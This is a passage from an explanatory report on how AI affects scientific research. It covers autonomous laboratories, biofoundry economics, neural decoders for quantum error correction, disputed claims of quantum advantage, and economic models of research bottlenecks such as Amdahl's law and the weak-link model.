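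The experiment also did not establish an acceleration factor, because no other search method ran alongside GPT-5 under the same conditions. The system tested about 24 times as many mixtures as Olsen and colleagues had, so its advantage came from running many more experiments rather than from needing fewer.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the result may not carry over to other proteins. One of the best recipes made only six of 12 other proteins in large enough amounts to see with a standard laboratory test.

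A later project gave the model more freedom to choose what to investigate. OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) describes how GPT-5.4 worked with a robotic laboratory run by the company Molecule.one. The model surprised chemists by proposing to add TEMPO, a mild oxidant, to a reaction that often gives low yields when used to make a type of molecule found in many drugs.

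The robots ran 10,080 reactions, and the average yield rose from 16.6% to 25.2%. When chemists repeated the reaction by hand with 14 pairs of ingredients, yields rose for 11 of them. These results are stronger evidence of a useful new idea than those of the protein experiment. However, people chose which four of the model's proposals to test, and independent laboratories had not yet reproduced the result when OpenAI announced it. The project took three months from the first prompt to sharing the results with outside experts.

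### The cost of running a biofoundry

A biofoundry makes this kind of automation available for many biological projects. In Ginkgo's laboratory, for example, each cart holds a robotic arm and one instrument, such as a centrifuge or an incubator, and a track carries samples between carts. According to the review *Protein engineering*, some robotic platforms can analyse tens of thousands of samples a day.

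Biofoundries are expensive to build, but the OECD considers their long-term running costs, such as staff and maintenance, a greater threat to their survival. Smith and colleagues write that reagents and consumables, not personnel, are the main cost of experiments in autonomous laboratories. Both can be right, because an extra experiment needs more chemicals but hardly any more staff, while a biofoundry has to pay its engineers even when the robots are idle.

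If a biofoundry's staff and maintenance cost $2 million a year, they add $20 to the cost of each sample when it handles 100,000 samples a year, but $200 when it handles 10,000. A biofoundry therefore needs a steady flow of work. One way to get this is to let outside scientists submit experiments over the internet, as the company Strateos did for the Wisconsin team. Rapp and colleagues put the cost of one 20-round search at $5,200, of which $1,500 was for the use of the laboratory and the rest for DNA and other supplies.

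Laboratories can struggle to find qualified staff whatever they pay. The OECD says too few people understand AI, automation and molecular biology, because most training programmes still cover a single discipline, and it calls this shortage a serious bottleneck. When a robot breaks down, a laboratory may need an engineer to get it running again and a biologist to recognise that the delay has spoiled the enzymes.

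### When the robots stop

At A-Lab in Berkeley, the robots work through the night, but a jammed rack, a spilled sample or an empty container can stop them. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) reports that a graduate student then gets an alert and can log in from bed, check the cameras and try to fix the problem. Early on, the team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so the robots could start it.

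Sisson also reports that A-Lab now repeats its cycle about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. That is the rate of experiments, not of discoveries, and it drops when a fault needs someone on site to fix it. If a rack jams at midnight and nobody frees it until eight in the morning, a laboratory that runs one two-hour experiment at a time loses four experiments.

Small failure rates also add up. If an experiment has ten steps and each works 99% of the time, it will fail about one time in ten. In the Wisconsin study, roughly 9% of experiments failed, probably because of errors in moving liquids.

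Unnoticed failures can do more damage, because the software learns from them. Twice, SAMPLE's checks missed faulty data, and the system recorded a heat tolerance for an enzyme that did not work. Rapp and colleagues deliberately left these errors in, and the searches recovered as more results came in. No later results would have corrected an error in the final round, so it made sense for people to remeasure the winning enzymes by hand.

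## AI and quantum technologies

Undetected errors are an even greater problem for quantum computers than for robotic laboratories, and AI is already helping to find them. It is less clear how quantum technology can help AI or scientific research. Quantum sensors are commercially available, but no quantum computer has yet clearly solved a useful problem in chemistry or AI better than an ordinary ("classical") computer.

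### How quantum error correction works

Heat, vibration, hardware defects and even cosmic rays can disturb a qubit (Google, *AlphaQubit tackles one of quantum computing's biggest challenges*, 2024). A classical computer can protect a bit by storing copies of it, but no machine can copy an unknown quantum state. Engineers therefore spread the information across many qubits, which Scientific American describes as redundancy without copies.

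1. Encode. The machine spreads one "logical" qubit over a grid of physical qubits.
2. Check. Extra qubits repeatedly test whether neighbouring qubits are consistent, without revealing the stored value.
3. Decode. Software called a decoder uses the failed checks to infer which errors probably happened.
4. Correct. The machine reverses those errors or allows for them in later steps.

Suppose three qubits in a row should all match. One check compares the first with the second, and another compares the second with the third. If only the first check fails, either the first qubit flipped or the other two both did. When each qubit has a 1% chance of flipping, the single flip is 99 times as likely, so the decoder picks that explanation. It is wrong only when at least two qubits flip, which happens about 0.03% of the time.

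Real decoding is harder, because qubits also suffer a kind of error that ordinary bits don't have, and the checks can give wrong results. In the surface code, the most common design for superconducting chips, a grid with d data qubits on each side has d² data qubits and d² − 1 check qubits. d is called the code distance, and it is the smallest number of physical errors that can corrupt the logical qubit without any check detecting them. A distance-3 code uses 17 qubits, and a distance-11 code uses 241.

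Larger grids help only if the physical qubits are good enough. On Google's Willow chip, the error rate halved with each step from a 3 × 3 grid to 5 × 5 and then 7 × 7, according to Physics Magazine. It reached 0.14% per round of checks, compared with about 0.3% for a single physical qubit. But breaking a common type of encryption would require an error rate below one in ten billion. If the rate kept halving, reaching that level would take 24 more steps, to a 55 × 55 grid with about 6,000 physical qubits per logical qubit.

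### What learned decoders improve

AlphaQubit, which Google announced in November 2024, is a neural network decoder that identifies errors in quantum computers. Google trained it on hundreds of millions of simulated examples, then on thousands of real ones. On 49 qubits of an older Google chip, it made 30% fewer errors than correlated matching, a leading conventional decoder, and 6% fewer than a highly accurate method that is too slow to be practical.

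A better decoder can reduce the number of qubits a machine needs. *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026) reports that each step up in grid size cut errors by a factor of 2.18 with AlphaQubit and 2.04 with correlated matching. Starting from Willow's 7 × 7 grid, errors would fall below one in ten billion at 51 × 51 with AlphaQubit and at 55 × 55 with correlated matching, so AlphaQubit would need about 14% fewer qubits. This saving is uncertain because AlphaQubit's factor has a margin of error of 0.09.

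The original AlphaQubit was too slow to use on a running quantum computer. It took about 24 microseconds to decode a round of checks, while a superconducting chip produces a new round every microsecond. After one second of computing, the decoder would have about 23 seconds of work left. Any operation that depended on its output would have to wait while more checks piled up.

*A scalable and real-time neural decoder for topological quantum codes* (Senior, Edlich and colleagues, 2025) introduced AlphaQubit 2, a faster successor to AlphaQubit that processes several rounds of error checks together. In simulations of hardware better than today's, the full version brought the error rate below one in ten billion with a distance-23 code, which uses 1,057 physical qubits.

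A smaller version of the decoder can process a round in under a microsecond, but only up to distance 11, where its error rate was 3.7 in a million. That is about twice the full version's rate and 37,000 times the target. It also keeps up with the colour code, an alternative that may need fewer qubits, up to distance 9. The delay between the last measurement and the final answer can approach 500 microseconds, and Senior and colleagues have not yet shortened it. They tested the decoder on simulations and recorded data, not on a running quantum computer.

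*Real-time Surface-Code Error Correction Using an FPGA-based Neural-Network Decoder* (2026) reports that, in a test on a running quantum chip, a neural network on a separate specialised chip decoded the error checks in 124 billionths of a second, and the full correction loop took 550 billionths. This was fast enough to keep up with the quantum chip, but the code had a distance of only 3. Learned decoders are an improvement, but they are not the main reason for recent progress, since Willow's result came mainly from better physical qubits.

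### Control, calibration and materials

AI can also help engineers operate quantum hardware. Devices differ slightly, so settings that suit one may not suit another. The OECD reports that reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error, can help control qubits and adapt algorithms to a particular machine. The laser controller that an AI agent wrote at QuEra is a small working example. It is hard to tell how much these tools improve a whole quantum computer, because engineers often upgrade the controls and the hardware together.

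There is less evidence that AI helps choose materials for qubits. Better materials would be useful because hardware defects cause errors, but the stability test used in AI searches for new crystals does not predict how many defects a finished chip will have. Argonne National Laboratory makes and studies qubit materials, but the OECD attributes Argonne's success to funding, shared facilities and links with industry, not to AI.

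### Why molecules suit quantum computers

Simulating molecules and materials is the leading proposed use of quantum computers because electrons follow quantum rules. If a molecule has 50 places where an electron could be, each either occupied or empty, there are 2⁵⁰, or about a million billion, possible arrangements. An exact calculation on a classical computer may need to store a number for each arrangement, which would take about 18 million gigabytes, and every extra place doubles the total. A quantum computer could represent the electrons' state with 50 qubits.

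The task also needs little data, since the input is a short description of the atoms and the output may be a single energy. Such a calculation could be the last step in a search that begins with AI. *Quantum computing and AI*, a Polytechnique Insights interview with the physicist Filippo Vicentini, describes a Microsoft project that used AI and conventional supercomputing to cut 32 million candidate battery materials to 18. Vicentini suggests that quantum computers could eventually take over the demanding calculations for the shortlisted materials.

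### Why large data sets do not

Training a neural network is the opposite kind of task, because it requires huge amounts of data. The OECD reports that researchers have lowered their expectations of quantum AI. Its main source is Vicentini, who had just reviewed submissions to a 2024 conference on quantum machine learning and found the mood worsening.

He gives three reasons. First, quantum computers read and write data slowly. Even on an optimistic view, he expected one five years later to do so only as fast as an average computer from around 2000, and speeding it up would cause more errors. Second, errors limit the machine to short calculations, and he thought full error correction was at least 15 years away. Third, the output is random, so users have to repeat a calculation many times. Estimating a probability to within about one percentage point can take 2,500 runs.

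Willow's results, published after the interview, make error correction look more promising, but they do not solve the loading problem. *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (Kammerlander, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about solving large systems of equations. In an idealised case, a quantum algorithm might handle a billion numbers in 30 steps instead of a billion. If the machine first has to load the numbers one at a time, the whole job still takes a billion steps. The algorithm keeps its advantage only if the data has enough structure to be loaded much faster and the user needs only a small part of the answer.

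Quantum science can help AI even without a quantum computer. The OECD's *How quantum technologies could open new frontiers for AI* describes companies that compress neural networks with tensor networks, a mathematical tool used in quantum physics. The compressed networks run on ordinary chips.

### Claims of quantum advantage

A quantum computer has an advantage when it does something that no classical computer can do in a reasonable time. Researchers have claimed this advantage several times, but a claim can fail when someone finds a better classical method.

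| Experiment | Quantum computer | Classical estimate at the time | Later classical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, random circuits (2019) | 200 seconds | 10,000 years | Faster, with better samples |
| Google, Quantum Echoes (2025) | 2.1 hours | 3.2 years | No known match |
| Q-CTRL, electrons in a line | Under 3 minutes | Over 160 hours | 166 seconds |
| IBM and Chicago, 64 qubits (2026) | 14.5 minutes | Infeasible | 14.4 minutes |

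Among claims of quantum advantage, Google's Quantum Echoes experiment has held up best. Google ran a sequence of operations on up to 65 qubits, disturbed one of them, ran the sequence backwards and measured how the disturbance had spread. *Quantum Advantage* (2026) reports an estimate that the same task would take the Frontier supercomputer 3.2 years, about 13,000 times as long as the experiment took. Another quantum computer could repeat the measurement to check the result.

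*Tensor Networks with Belief Propagation Cannot Feasibly Simulate Google's Quantum Echoes Experiment* (2026) rules out one leading classical method. *A provably efficient classical algorithm for simulating OTOC(1) in 1D* (Lewis, 2026) gives an efficient method for a simpler version with the qubits in a line, but it does not directly apply to Google's experiment. Google's result is strong evidence of a quantum advantage in physics, though not yet in chemistry. Nicholas Rubin, Google's chief quantum chemist, told SiliconANGLE (2025) that the company hopes to use the Quantum Echoes algorithm to extend nuclear magnetic resonance, a standard way to study the shapes of molecules.

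The claim by Q-CTRL, a quantum software company, did not last as long. The company used an IBM processor to simulate electrons moving along a line of 60 sites and reported a 3,000-fold speed-up over classical simulation. *Pushing the Classical Frontier of 1D Fermi-Hubbard Quench Dynamics* (2026) cut the advantage to about 36-fold by making better use of the problem's symmetries and of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that also run most AI. Two months later, *Fast classical simulation of 'Fast, accurate, high-resolution simulation of large-scale Fermi-Hubbard models'* (Ouyang, Chi and Chan, 2026) reproduced all 7,260 measured quantities in less time than the quantum processor had needed, using at most 120 GPUs.

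IBM and the University of Chicago tried to solve a different problem, which is that answers no classical computer can calculate are hard to check. In *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity*, Martiel, Chung and colleagues (2026) built error checks into the circuit so that they could guarantee a fidelity of at least 0.349, where 1 means the quantum state is exactly as intended. Their first circuit, announced in July, had its qubits in a line, and other researchers soon simulated it. The team then arranged 64 qubits in a ring to make simulation harder.

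In November, *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments* (Qiu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) showed that eight GPUs could match the new circuit's speed with a guaranteed fidelity of at least 0.908. The checks had made this easier. Operations called T gates make a circuit hard to simulate classically, but the designers could put them only where they would not disturb the checks. Only one of the 314 T gates was in the first 50 of the circuit's 73 layers, and T gates near the end add little to the classical computation.

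Many physics simulations have a different weakness. In *Probing the classical complexity of quantum dynamics experiments*, Schuster and Elben (2026) explain that a classical program can often predict a measurement on a few qubits by tracking only simple relationships between small groups of them. It can ignore the complicated relationships among many qubits because they barely affect the result.

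Some claims from 2026 are too recent to judge. IBM's *Quantum advantage through trusted quantum computation* announced two materials simulations by teams from the companies Qedma and Algorithmiq, and said IBM expected competition with classical methods to continue.

### Doubts about chemistry

A quantum computer could win one of these contests and still be no better than a classical computer for chemistry. In *Evaluating the evidence for exponential quantum advantage in ground-state quantum chemistry* (2023), Lee and colleagues studied the calculation of a molecule's lowest energy and did not find evidence of an exponential advantage across the molecules that interest chemists. With such an advantage, the computation needed on a classical computer would multiply with each atom or so added, while the computation needed on a quantum computer would grow much more slowly.

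Lee and colleagues gave two main reasons. Classical chemists rarely need all of those million billion numbers, because good approximations exploit the structure of real molecules. The quantum method also works well only if it starts from a state that resembles the answer, and such a state may become harder to find as molecules grow. The team accepted that quantum computers might still offer smaller, useful speed-ups.

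Later work has not settled the question. Kammerlander and colleagues, who include researchers at Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, divide progress into stages. An algorithm reaches Stage I when there is evidence for a speed-up in principle, Stage II when people can produce specific problems on which it should beat the best classical methods, and Stage III when those problems matter in practice. Their compendium lists calculating lowest energies under Stage I. *Captured weight and boundary leakage bound the error of sample-based spectral functions* (2026) reports that classical computers can now reproduce the energies from one family of quantum chemistry circuits, including those from an experiment with 77 qubits.

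The best reply to Lee and colleagues is that a speed-up does not have to be exponential to be useful. But Kammerlander and colleagues expect it will need to be more than quadratic, because a quadratic speed-up is unlikely to make up for the overhead of error correction on early machines.

A quadratic speed-up cuts N steps to the square root of N, while a cubic one cuts them to the cube root. Suppose a million classical processors each perform a billion steps a second, and an error-corrected quantum computer performs 10,000. The quantum computer finishes first only on problems that would take both machines longer than about four months if the speed-up is quadratic, or about 30 seconds if it is cubic.

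### The Quantum for Bio challenge

The Quantum for Bio challenge, run by the US non-profit Wellcome Leap, tested whether quantum computers could already help with biology. Wellcome Leap spent $40 million on research from 2023 and offered up to $10 million in prizes (Wellcome Leap, 2026). Twelve teams started and six reached the final phase.

| | $2 million prize | $5 million grand prize |
|---|---|---|
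| Qubits | More than 50 | About 100–200 |
| Steps in sequence | 1,000–10,000 | 100,000–10 million |
| Advantage over classical methods | A clear path towards it | Demonstrated |

In April 2026, Wellcome Leap awarded a $2 million prize to Algorithmiq, which had worked with IBM and the Cleveland Clinic, but announced no grand prize winner. The University of Oxford, which led another finalist team, gives the grand prize's target range for qubits and steps.

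Algorithmiq's team studied a light-activated cancer drug. The drug's effect depends on the higher-energy (excited) states it enters when it absorbs light. Classical software selected the most important part of the molecule, a quantum computer ran circuits for its ordinary and excited states, and classical software processed the results. The circuits used up to 100 qubits, according to IBM.

The team showed that the whole process works on real hardware, but not that it beats the best classical calculation or leads to a better drug. The larger number of steps is a serious obstacle. If each step has a 0.1% chance of error, a run of 1,000 steps finishes without an error 37% of the time, but a run of 100,000 steps almost never does. A quantum advantage therefore probably depends on error correction, and so partly on better decoders.

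The Oxford team's project with the Sanger Institute is an example of the data-loading problem. The team encoded the genome of the hepatitis D virus on an IBM quantum computer and retrieved it. No whole genome had been encoded this way before, but a classical computer can store and retrieve one easily, so any benefit would have to come from later analysis.

### Why sensors are closer to use

Qubits' sensitivity to disturbances such as magnetic fields makes them unreliable in a computer but useful in a sensor designed to detect those disturbances. A sensor also doesn't need thousands of qubits to work together through millions of steps. OECD's *Quantum and AI* reports that companies already sell several quantum sensors, including medical devices that scan the brain.

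OECD's *Why quantum technologies need AI* describes how AI can help here too, by separating weak signals from noise. Suppose the random noise in one reading is ten times as strong as the signal. Averaging 100 readings brings the noise down to the level of the signal. If an AI filter first halved the noise, 25 readings would be enough, so a biologist could follow a process that happens four times as fast.

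Future quantum sensors might work inside living cells. The OECD describes one that researchers engineered from a fluorescent jellyfish protein. Cells can make the protein themselves, and it detects tiny changes in its surroundings. It might one day track chemical signals or early signs of disease. Another protein, from the eyes of robins, responded in the laboratory to magnetic fields as weak as the Earth's, which may help explain how the birds navigate. Neither protein has led to a commercial device.

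The main benefit of such sensors for biology could be new data. They could help build archives like the one AlphaFold learned from, although someone would still have to make the measurements.

### Which links exist today

The best-supported link is AI's contribution to quantum technology, through decoders and control software. Quantum sensors are the clearest link in the other direction because some are already in use, though those that work inside cells are still experimental. Using quantum computers to speed up drug or materials discovery is still a prospect, and using them to speed up AI training is a more distant one.

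The two technologies could one day speed each other up. Quantum computers would calculate the properties of materials, AI models would learn from the results, and engineers would use the models' predictions to build better qubits. The first step is still missing, but the contest over quantum advantage has produced better classical software, which scientists can use now. Wellcome Leap lists improved classical methods among the results of its challenge, and the programs that outperformed Q-CTRL's experiment can simulate electrons for longer than the quantum processor did.

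## How slow steps limit the whole of research

In each of these fields, AI has made some steps of research much faster and left others almost unchanged. Computer engineers use a formula called Amdahl's law to work out how much a whole job gains when only part of it speeds up. If a share p of the total time becomes s times faster, then:

speed-up of the whole = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Suppose a drug programme takes five years of discovery, six years of trials and one year of regulatory review. If AI makes discovery ten times faster, the whole programme takes 7.5 years instead of 12, which makes it 1.6 times as fast. Even if discovery were instant, trials and review would still take seven years.

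| Change | Discovery | Trials | Review | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 years | 6 years | 1 year | 12 years | – |
| Discovery ten times faster | 0.5 | 6 | 1 | 7.5 | 1.6 times |
| Instant discovery | 0 | 6 | 1 | 7 | 1.7 times |
| Trials twice as fast | 5 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 1.3 times |
| Discovery ten times faster, trials twice as fast | 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 4.5 | 2.7 times |

Shortening trials saves a larger share of total research time once discovery is fast. Halving a six-year trial period saves three years, which is 25% of a 12-year programme but 40% of one that faster discovery has already cut to 7.5 years.

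### Better candidates instead of faster ones

Amdahl's law describes how long one programme takes, but the number of drugs approved also depends on how many programmes fail, and most do. If 10% of the drugs that enter trials win approval, a company needs ten programmes per approval on average. If AI chooses better candidates and the rate rises to 20%, the company needs only five, though each takes as long as before.

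Suppose the company can afford to keep 20 drugs in trials at a time, and each stays in them for six years. About 3.3 drugs finish each year, so at a 10% success rate the company gets one approval every three years. At 20%, it gets one every 18 months. Discovering drugs instantly would not change either figure, because all 20 trial places are full.

Doubling the success rate therefore doubles the flow of new drugs, whereas instant discovery would less than double the speed of a single programme. It doesn't help a patient waiting for one particular drug. The higher success rate is also still a hope, since AI-discovered drugs have so far succeeded in phase 2 about as often as other drugs.

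### The weak-link model

Amdahl's law assumes that nothing can make up for a slow step. Economists use a more general formula that lets this vary. With two equally important tasks, whose outputs are X₁ and X₂, it is:

total output = (½X₁^ρ + ½X₂^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for a shortage of another. When σ is below 1, the tasks are complements, and the scarcer one largely determines the total. The table shows how the total changes when both tasks start with an output of 1 and only one improves.

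| σ | Total after a 100-fold improvement | Total after an unlimited improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 50.5 | Unlimited |
| 1 | 10 | Unlimited |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 0 (no substitution) | 1 | 1 |

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones call this a "weak link" model and apply it to both research and ordinary production. When σ is below 1, automating a fixed share of research tasks speeds up growth temporarily, after which the number of human researchers again limits the pace. If AI automates a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, growth can stay higher because the same researchers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. Growth becomes explosive only if AI automates all the tasks.

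Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give a simple formula for the most that an economy can gain. If tasks that account for a share s of costs become infinitely productive and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of:

(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

If the steps that speed up account for a third of costs, the gain is at most 1.14 times when σ is 0.25, 1.5 times when it is 0.5 and 3.38 times when it is 0.75. At 0.5, the formula gives the same limit as Amdahl's law.

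Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, reaches a higher limit for a research laboratory that spends a third of its budget on machines and other non-labour inputs. With σ at 0.5, infinitely productive machines would multiply its rate of progress by 2.25 instead of 1.5, because the laboratory can move the money it saves to its human researchers. Their budget grows by half, which multiplies the first gain of 1.5 by another 1.5. The limit of 2.25 is reasonable when a laboratory is short of staff, but 1.5 is the better guide when it is waiting for a one-year trial to end, since extra money may not help.

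Taking over more kinds of work raises the limit much further:

| What AI does infinitely well | Highest possible rate of progress |
|---|---|
| Half of the non-labour tasks | 1.44 times today's |
| All of the non-labour tasks | 2.25 times |
| Those and 25% of researchers' tasks | 4 times |
| Those and 90% of researchers' tasks | 225 times |

A tenfold acceleration would require AI to take over just over half of researchers' tasks, however brilliantly it did them.

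These limits depend heavily on σ. Benjamin Jones takes the value of 0.5 from his earlier study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which covered hundreds of scientific and technological fields. That study estimated σ from differences between the people on research teams, so it is only indirect evidence about AI. Benjamin Jones also points out that a computer can do in a minute a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up nearly as much. Charles Jones adds in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that people still have to decide which calculation to run and which hypothesis to test.

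History suggests that bottlenecks do ease, though gradually. Jones and Tonetti estimate that US businesses would have lost 87% of their productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks. This rough estimate falls to 57% if σ is 0.1 instead of 0.3, and they used ChatGPT to judge which tasks companies had automated and when. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement about AI and growth to how seriously each side takes these bottlenecks.

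### The slow steps

Waiting for living things is one of the hardest steps to shorten. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and used to work in biology, writes that experiments on cells can take days or weeks, those on animals can take months, and those on people often take years. Many also have to happen in sequence, because each depends on the last.

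Suppose a project needs ten mouse experiments in a row, each lasting 13 weeks and followed by a week of analysis. The project would take 140 weeks. An AI system that did the analysis instantly would cut this to 130 weeks. A system that chose experiments well enough to need only five would cut it to 70 weeks, even if each analysis still took a week.

A lack of data can hold up even the best thinkers. Amodei's example is particle physics, where researchers have many theories but too few measurements from accelerators to choose between them. In biology, he thinks the problem is the quality of data more than the quantity, because it is hard to isolate one effect from the thousands of other things happening in a cell. Inconsistent data is also a problem. For example, materials databases can contain conflicting information about whether the same crystal is stable.

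Equipment and staff also limit research. Much of a laboratory's non-labour budget goes on buildings, materials and instruments that software can't replace, which is why the limit in Benjamin Jones's model falls to 1.44 when AI does only half of the non-labour tasks. New tools can also create new work for people. Jones cites the economist Bronwyn Hall's observation that computers transformed important tasks in particle physics, but people still do a large share of the research.

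Checking other people's results is also slow. *The Need for Verification* (2025) describes a growing mismatch between the speed at which AI generates hypotheses from data and the speed at which experts can evaluate them by hand. A-Lab's robots made their reported materials in 17 days, but the correction that settled part of the dispute about those materials appeared more than two years after the original paper.

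Regulation has a smaller direct effect in the drug example, where halving the review time would save only six months. But regulators also influence how large and long trials have to be. Amodei accepts that bureaucracy slows trials down, but argues that much of the delay comes from testing drugs that barely work. The statistics support this. If a drug's effect is a fifth of a standard deviation (the normal variation between patients), a trial needs about 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If the effect is four times as large, about 25 per group are enough.

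Amodei's best example is the mRNA vaccines for Covid-19, which regulators approved in nine months. The trials were quick because the vaccines worked very well, but also because the virus was spreading so fast that many unvaccinated volunteers soon caught it. Trials take longer when a disease progresses slowly. The main results of rentosertib's phase 3 trial, for example, are due three years after it began.

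### What it costs to check a result

AI has advanced unevenly across the sciences partly because checking results costs far more in some fields than in others. Zitnik and her colleagues point out that nearly free checking has already helped AI systems improve known results on mathematical problems open for decades, whereas tests in biomedicine are slow and costly.

| Field | How researchers check a result | Speed | What may remain uncertain |
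|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Proof-checking software | Often seconds or minutes | Whether the formal statement matches the intended question |
| Software | Automated tests | Often minutes | How the program behaves in untested cases |
| Enzymes | Heating samples, as SAMPLE does | About nine hours, including making the enzyme | Whether the enzyme works outside the laboratory |
| Inorganic crystals | Furnaces and X-rays, as at A-Lab | About 21 recipes a day | Whether the crystal is disordered or already known |
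| Drugs | A phase 3 trial, such as rentosertib's | About three years | Rare or long-term side effects |

Tests in biology also often give only partial evidence, whereas a valid computer-checked proof settles its question in one run. Suppose a hypothesis has a 50% chance of being true, and a laboratory test gives the right answer 70% of the time. One positive result raises the chance to 70%. Raising it above 95% takes four independent positive results with no negatives, so if each test lasts a month and they run one after another, testing a single hypothesis to that level takes at least four months.

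Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?* gives similar reasons for expecting software to change sooner than drug development. Programmers can try something, see whether it roughly works and try again without a laboratory or clinical trial, and there are plenty of examples to train AI on. Benjamin Jones likewise expects that a superintelligent system could speed up pure mathematics or software design enormously, but might speed up drug development or particle physics only modestly.

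### Whether AI can work around the limits

Amodei accepts that slow steps will limit AI at first, but he argues that they become easier to change over time because an AI system far more capable than today's could work on them directly. It might develop tests on cells that replace animal experiments, design better instruments, or find ways to make clinical trials cheaper and less necessary. In the weak-link model, this means that AI takes over more tasks, or that σ rises as people find substitutes for the slow ones.

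Amodei supports this with the history of biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, accounts for more than half of the field's progress. Small groups tend to make these discoveries, often with little funding, which suggests to him that ingenuity is scarcer than money or laboratory time. Many of the discoveries also don't depend on one another, so many AI systems could pursue them at once. He therefore expects decades of biological progress to fit into a few years.

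One of his main examples is CRISPR, a gene-editing tool that scientists adapted from the immune system of bacteria. Biologists had seen the relevant DNA in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Cleverer scientists might well have realised this sooner, but some of the delay arose because biologists had not yet done the necessary experiments. They did not show that CRISPR protects bacteria until 2007, and did not identify an essential part of the editing system until 2011. Hindsight also makes it easy to overlook the other curious findings of the 1980s that led nowhere.

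Some readers think Amodei concedes too much. A commenter in the LessWrong forum discussion *Dario Amodei — Machines of Loving Grace* doubts that anyone can confidently rule out speeding up or avoiding most of these bottlenecks.

In *Could AI slow science?* (2025), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan describe a "production-progress paradox", in which scientists produce far more papers without making correspondingly more progress. In their *Response to ASAP Request for Information* (2025), written for two US senators, they argue that AI could widen this gap because it makes papers easier to produce, while reviewers are already overloaded and often lack the expertise to evaluate AI methods.

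This is a stronger claim than Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one step can never slow down the whole. An invented example shows how a slowdown could happen. Reviewers receive 1,000 papers, 200 of them flawed, and catch 80% of the flawed ones. Journals publish the rest, which are 800 sound papers and 40 flawed ones. AI then doubles the number of submissions, so reviewers have half as long for each paper and catch only 40% of the flawed ones. Journals now publish 1,600 sound papers and 240 flawed ones.

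Readers used to find a flaw in about one paper in 21, and now find one in about eight. Whether science has slowed down depends on how much effort each flawed paper wastes. Science still gains if that effort is worth two sound papers, but would have been better off without the extra submissions if it is worth more than four.

Kapoor and Narayanan have good evidence that such flaws are common. They collected errors affecting more than 600 papers in 30 fields. One frequent error is training a model on some of the data later used to test it, which makes the model look more accurate than it is. They also cite a review of over 400 papers on using AI to diagnose Covid-19, which found that none had produced a clinically useful tool. But the 600 papers came from reviews that were looking for errors, so the number does not show how common errors are in AI-based research generally.

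They also warn that accurate predictions can hide a lack of understanding. For centuries, astronomers predicted the planets' movements well with models that wrongly put the Earth at the centre. A drug model could likewise predict which molecules bind to a protein without explaining why, and scientists might stop looking for the explanation.

AI could also relieve the bottleneck that Kapoor and Narayanan describe. Software can look for test data that has leaked into training, and Kapoor and Narayanan recommend developing AI tools to detect common errors. Such tools would help most where reviewers can check a result by reading it or rerunning the code, and much less where someone has to repeat a six-month experiment.

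The two sides are partly talking about different things. Amodei describes future systems that can do nearly everything a biologist does, including directing experiments, while Kapoor and Narayanan describe what happens when scientists use AI under today's incentives. So AI could flood journals with weak papers now and still shorten the slow steps later.

### What would count as evidence

One way to test these views is to repeat a random sample of a field's findings every few years. Suppose a field publishes 1,000 findings a year, half of which hold up, and AI then doubles the field's output to 2,000. If half still hold up, the field has twice as many reliable findings, and checking has not limited it. If only a quarter hold up, it has the same 500 as before. If even fewer do, it has fewer reliable findings than before, as Kapoor and Narayanan fear. Repeating 100 findings in each period would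 be enough to tell a half from a quarter.

If Amodei is right, drug developers should also need to run fewer animal experiments one after another, important new laboratory tools should appear more often than about once a year, and tests on cells should better predict what happens in patients. For drugs, the earliest clear sign would probably be a higher success rate in phase 2 trials, because those results come years before regulators can approve a treatment.

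## Whether science as a whole is speeding up

Repeating a random sample of experiments is expensive, so most studies of science as a whole use databases of papers instead. A database can show how many scientists use AI, how much they publish and which topics they choose, but not whether their findings are true or useful. The strongest evidence of faster discovery comes from mathematics, where software can check whether results are correct.

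### How many papers involve AI

In *Oil & Water?*, Duede, Dolan and colleagues (2024) searched the abstracts of roughly 80 million papers in 20 fields for AI-related terms. They started with obvious terms such as "machine learning", used software to find words that appear in similar contexts, and asked experts to remove misleading ones such as "ML", which can also mean millilitre. They counted a paper as "AI-engaged" if its abstract contained at least one of the remaining terms. The share of such papers rose about thirteenfold between 1985 and 2022, to nearly 9%.

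That figure includes philosophers who criticise AI and computer scientists who build it, as well as chemists who use it. In *When AI Meets Science*, Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026) tried to count only the users. They used a language model to identify the research methods in the abstracts of 227 million works and class each method as AI or not. They then calculated the share of works using AI among those that reported any method. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* has newer figures, but it counts AI-related publications more loosely and divides the fields differently.

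| Field | Castro-Torres and colleagues, 2024 | Stanford HAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical sciences | 10.7%, including engineering and computer science | 5.8% |
| Life sciences | 4.4% | 6.5% |
| Earth science | – | 8.8% |
| Health sciences | 3.8% | – |
| Social sciences and humanities | 2.8% | – |

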